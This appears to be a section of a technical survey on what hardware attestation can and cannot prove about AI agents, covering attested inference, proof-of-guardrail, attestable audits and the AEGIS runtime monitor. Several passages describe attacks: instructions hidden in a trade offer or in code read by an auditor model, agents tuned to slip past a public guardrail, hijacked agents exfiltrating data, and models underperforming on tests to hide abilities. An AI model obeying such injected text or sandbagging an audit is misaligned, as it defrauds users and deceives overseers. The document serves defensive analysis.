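Suppose the trading agent's quote is fresh, its hardware is sound, its key has never left the TEE, and its program hasn't changed since launch. The marketplace then knows which program signs the orders, but it can't tell whether the next order will be sensible.

The agent's code carries out what a language model writes. What the model writes depends on its weights, which nobody can read like source code, and on text that arrives after the launch measurement, such as customers' requests, other traders' offers and web pages. A model's output is also usually partly random, so the same weights and input can give different outputs, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

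An attacker can make an intact agent misbehave without changing its program. A rival trader might hide a sentence in the description of an offer, telling any agent that reads it to sell its holdings at a tenth of the market price. If the model obeys, the measured code signs the order with the attested key, and every check in the earlier sections passes. Training may also have left the model with a bad goal or harmful tendency that nobody has noticed. This can do the same damage without an attacker, and a hash of the weights wouldn't reveal it.

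### Attributing an act and predicting the next one

With a quote and a signature, the marketplace can attribute the order to the published program. This helps in a dispute because the operator can't claim that somebody forged the order, and an investigator knows which code to examine. But predicting what the program will do next requires evidence about its behavior, which neither the quote nor the signature provides.

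Allen and colleagues define computational integrity as assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. They separate this from the question of whether the program reflects what its user wanted. They also note that a trusted computer can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Likewise, an agent that reads prices from an attested source may still be reading wrong prices.

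Showing that a program wrote a message doesn't rule out human influence on what it wrote. An operator who can send the agent messages or edit its notes may be able to get it to write almost anything, and its signature on the result would be genuine. TEE_HEE's developers gave up the password to its X account, but they could presumably still write to it there, as anyone could.

Otsuka and colleagues define an AI agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what someone declares it to be and what others observe it doing. Attestation supports the declaration, and researchers have tried to add evidence about behavior. Their systems support different claims: that a particular model gave an answer, that a safety check ran, that a model or program once passed a test, or that an agent's actions complied with a rule.

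### This code ran

Code attestation usually identifies the program that calls the model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend it to individual answers. Their system runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For each answer, the quote covers hashes of the question, the answer, the model, and the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers for the model), along with the GPU's own attestation. In a conversation, it also covers a hash of everything said so far. The claim for one answer is then

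r = M(T(H ‖ q))

where q is the question, H the earlier conversation, T the tokenizer, M the model and r the answer.

If the trading agent's model ran in this system, an investigator who obtained the conversation could confirm that nobody had edited it and look for the rival's hidden sentence. The attribution would then include the text that led to the order as well as the program that signed it.

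The time that attestation adds depends on how often the system has to hash the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, a proof for a single prompt took 43 seconds, 27 of them for hashing, compared with 15 seconds for the same work on the same kind of machine without the measurements. A session of 50 prompts took only 29 seconds longer with attestation (256 seconds instead of 227), because one round of hashing served the whole session. Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead for the single prompt as 66%, which is its share of the total time, and the attested run took nearly three times as long as the unattested one.

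They also modeled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, and found that an attacker who controls the host can't forge or replay the evidence. Their model excludes physical attacks and side channels, so it doesn't cover an attacker with an interposer on the memory bus.

The marketplace would know that this model gave this answer at this point in the conversation, but the answer could still be false or foolish, and the model might answer differently if asked again.

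### This check ran

Developers often say that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages and actions, protects their users. But a user chatting with the agent can't tell whether the developer has switched the guardrail off. A team from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California addressed this problem in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They tested their system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and talk to people on chat platforms.

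The developer starts a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, inside an AWS Nitro enclave, and the platform measures the wrapper. The developer then loads his private agent into the wrapper, including any prompts he wants to keep secret. The measurement doesn't cover the agent or its prompts. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so the wrapper can apply the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. When the agent produces a response r to a message x, the wrapper requests an attestation document that contains Hash(x, r). The user makes the usual checks on the document and compares its hash with one computed from x and r.

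The team's Telegram demonstration hashed only the response, not the user's message. This is a weakness for short answers because a dishonest developer could present an attested "yes" from one conversation as the answer in another.

The team tested the check by tampering with each part. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement didn't match in any of 10 trials. The signature check failed in all 100 trials with an altered byte in the attestation document, and the hash check failed in all 100 with an altered response. These tests confirm that the team connected the hashes and signatures correctly, but none of them included an agent that tries to get around the guardrail from inside the enclave.

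Running in the enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower:

| Step | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing a response to a ToxicChat message | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing a response to a factual question | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The enclave needs a larger server because it keeps its operating system and all its software in memory. The larger server raised the price from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or from about $8 to $140 a month.

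The guardrails made many mistakes. On the ToxicChat test set, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Its F1 score for unsafe content, which reflects both kinds of error, was 0.56 out of a possible 1. Loki caught 81% of the false material in its test but rejected 39% of the true material.

The team therefore warns against presenting a proof that the guardrail ran as a "proof of safety". They also warn that a malicious developer can study the guardrail, which has to be public so that users can recognize its measurement, and adjust his agent until harmful messages pass. Their example is a financial news agent that gives users false advice with a valid proof attached. The private agent might also be able to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, they suggest letting developers load only prompts, not code.

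The hardware's evidence also covers only part of the guardrail. In the tests, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, the same outside service that TEE_HEE used. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a verdict, but it doesn't cover the machine that produced it. The team leaves users to decide whether to trust such services, and recommends that they insist on guardrails that independent researchers have tested.

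A marketplace with a valid proof could still receive a fraudulent offer that the guardrail let through. If the marketplace requires a guardrail it has tested itself, it will at least know roughly how often to expect this.

### This model once passed this test

A test result is evidence about behavior, but a developer could test one model and deploy another. In the system that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose, a user can check that the model answering him is the one that got the published score. The developer doesn't have to reveal the model, and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the test questions, which makes it harder for the developer to train the model on them. It works as follows:

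1. A TEE starts from a public image, generates a key pair, and attests the public key.
2. The developer encrypts the model for this TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements.
4. It attests the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This attestation goes into a public transparency log.
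5. Another TEE later serves the model to users. It refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.
6. With each reply, the user gets an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an AWS Nitro enclave without a GPU. They compared it with the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU server. Speed and price are given for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

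| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies to ToxicChat prompts | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU run, but its own prices show that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles that cost, bringing the attested test to about 48 times the cost of the GPU run. The paper gives an expected overhead of about five times for a version with a confidential GPU.

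Measurements by Chantasantitam and colleagues on such a GPU suggest that attestation itself adds little time. With the test questions in protected memory, hashing and attestation added 1% to 2.5% to the time for a full run of MMLU. Their baseline was already a confidential machine, so these figures exclude the TEE's own overhead.

Large datasets often don't fit in protected memory, and the program reads records from the host's disk in random order as it needs them. The host could change a record between the hashing and the reading. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record dᵢ with its position i at the moment the program reads it, and multiply the results in a finite field:

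h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

The program can read the records in any order and get the same product, but the product changes if the host alters a record or swaps two of them. With this method, the overhead for MMLU rose to between 8% and 11%.

Their evidence also forms a chain. One quote can show that training on a certain dataset produced a model with hash m, another that the model with hash m scored 70% on a test, and a third that the model with hash m wrote a particular answer. A regulator could check all three without seeing the model or the training data.

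The score may still be weak evidence of what matters to the marketplace. Even if a model gave no harmful replies to 500 test prompts, its true failure rate could be about 0.6%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 500 (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent making 1,000 decisions a day would fail about six times a day. This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, but an attacker will look for ones that don't. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in tests, so a model could hide a dangerous ability from the auditor.

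The tested model might not be the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to test a compressed model and deploy the full version. An attestation proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and the scores in the table differ by several points. Their design also starts each user's session with empty memory. An agent that keeps notes and uses tools would be a different system from the one tested, even with identical weights.

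### This private code once passed an audit

A developer who keeps an agent's code secret can offer an audit instead of the source. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes having a public language model check the private code during attestation for concerns the user has raised. It claims only a "soft guarantee" for the result.

Imamura describes how to tie such an audit to a running program. The developer makes an attested build in one TEE and audits the source in another, and each TEE issues a certificate:

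- The build certificate contains a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings, and the measurement of the finished program.
- The audit certificate contains the same two hashes, the settings of the audit, and the verdict. It can also contain a hash of private material that the audit used, such as a mathematical proof.

The marketplace checks that both certificates are for the same source and build settings, and that the measurement in the build certificate matches the one in the agent's quote. It then knows that the running program was built from source code that received this verdict, without having seen the program or the source. As with other attested builds, the build program must be public, and so must the auditor.

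The auditor in Imamura's prototype is Bandit, which runs in an SGX enclave and scans Python code for known insecure patterns. A clean result means that Bandit found none of those patterns. If the auditor used fuzzing instead, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, a clean result would show only that nothing failed during that run. A formal proof could establish a property for every input, if its assumptions hold.

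The developer also chooses which certificates to show. He could run twenty audits and publish the only one his program passed. Imamura therefore advises relying parties to specify the audits they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents.

Tools like Bandit can't determine whether the code does what its documentation says. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, puts a language model in the TEE to answer such questions. The model can search and read the private files, but can reply to the outsider only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit key. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private and checking five properties described in each paper. He reports that the system could distinguish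 the right code from wrong code supplied as a control.

This test doesn't show how the auditor would handle a developer who tries to deceive it. Such a developer could put a comment in their code telling the model to ignore errors, and Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such instructions out, since the auditor has to read the files. Rowstron relies on deterrence instead. The auditor and the developer both sign a running hash of every file and message they exchange, so the developer can't later deny what they showed. The auditor also sends the full record to both the developer and the outsider, encrypted under the developer's key, so the outsider can't read it unless the developer unlocks it, for example under a court order.

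Rowstron's prototype can also send its questions to a larger commercial model, which then sees parts of the private code. The developer chooses the model and supplies the access key. An outsider using this mode has to trust a model that runs outside the TEE and that the audited party chose.

Even an honest and competent audit can miss a flaw that nobody asked about. An audit of an AI agent also covers only what the developer submitted. If the developer submits the code but not the model, the audit may establish that the agent never exports its key or exceeds a spending limit, but not what kind of orders the model will write within that limit.

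### These actions fitted this rule

A monitor can check what an agent does, as an alternative to testing it in advance. AEGIS, a monitor that Li and colleagues designed for supercomputers, checks the agent's actions against rules for its current job. The rules can cover which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how long it may run and how much data it may send. A user can write the rules by hand or start from a template, or a language model can derive them from the job's description. AEGIS then ties the signed rules to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute looser ones.

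Li and colleagues built it to catch hijacked agents, since such an agent still has valid credentials and passes every identity check. They used four kinds of attack. One hid instructions in a shared data file, and another hid them in a temporary folder that a different job on the same machine could write to. A third used a compromised tool, and in the fourth, several agents worked together to smuggle data out.

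The AEGIS paper reports two sets of tests, which support different conclusions. The first ran the working system on a real server and staged each of four attacks three times. AEGIS detected all twelve attempts, typically within half a second. The delay arose because reports went out once a second and the attacks began about halfway between two reports. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time.

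In the second set, they replayed fixed sequences of actions in a simulation. AEGIS again detected all four kinds of attack. Three conventional defenses (a filter for leaked data, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each caught two of the four, and an analysis of each agent on its own caught none. The simulation also tested for false alarms, and six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total set off no alerts. By the same arithmetic as for the 500 prompts, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7% per action, or more if actions in the same workflow resemble each other. Li and colleagues also say that it doesn't rule out false alarms.

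AEGIS detects violations after they happen. It can then slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, or stop it. In the tests on the real server, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine before AEGIS detected the attack. That is very little scientific data, but it is enough to hold a private key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. An agent's payment might also be irreversible after half a second. Checking such actions before they run, as the policies in Omega do, gives better protection.

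Li and colleagues regard the quality of the rules as the main limitation, because an action that no rule forbids isn't a violation. Someone therefore has to anticipate what could go wrong. Li and colleagues recommend that people review any rules a language model has drafted. A rule requiring prices to stay within 5% of the market would flag the trading agent's sale at a tenth of the market price, but if the rules limited only order size, the report would show full compliance.
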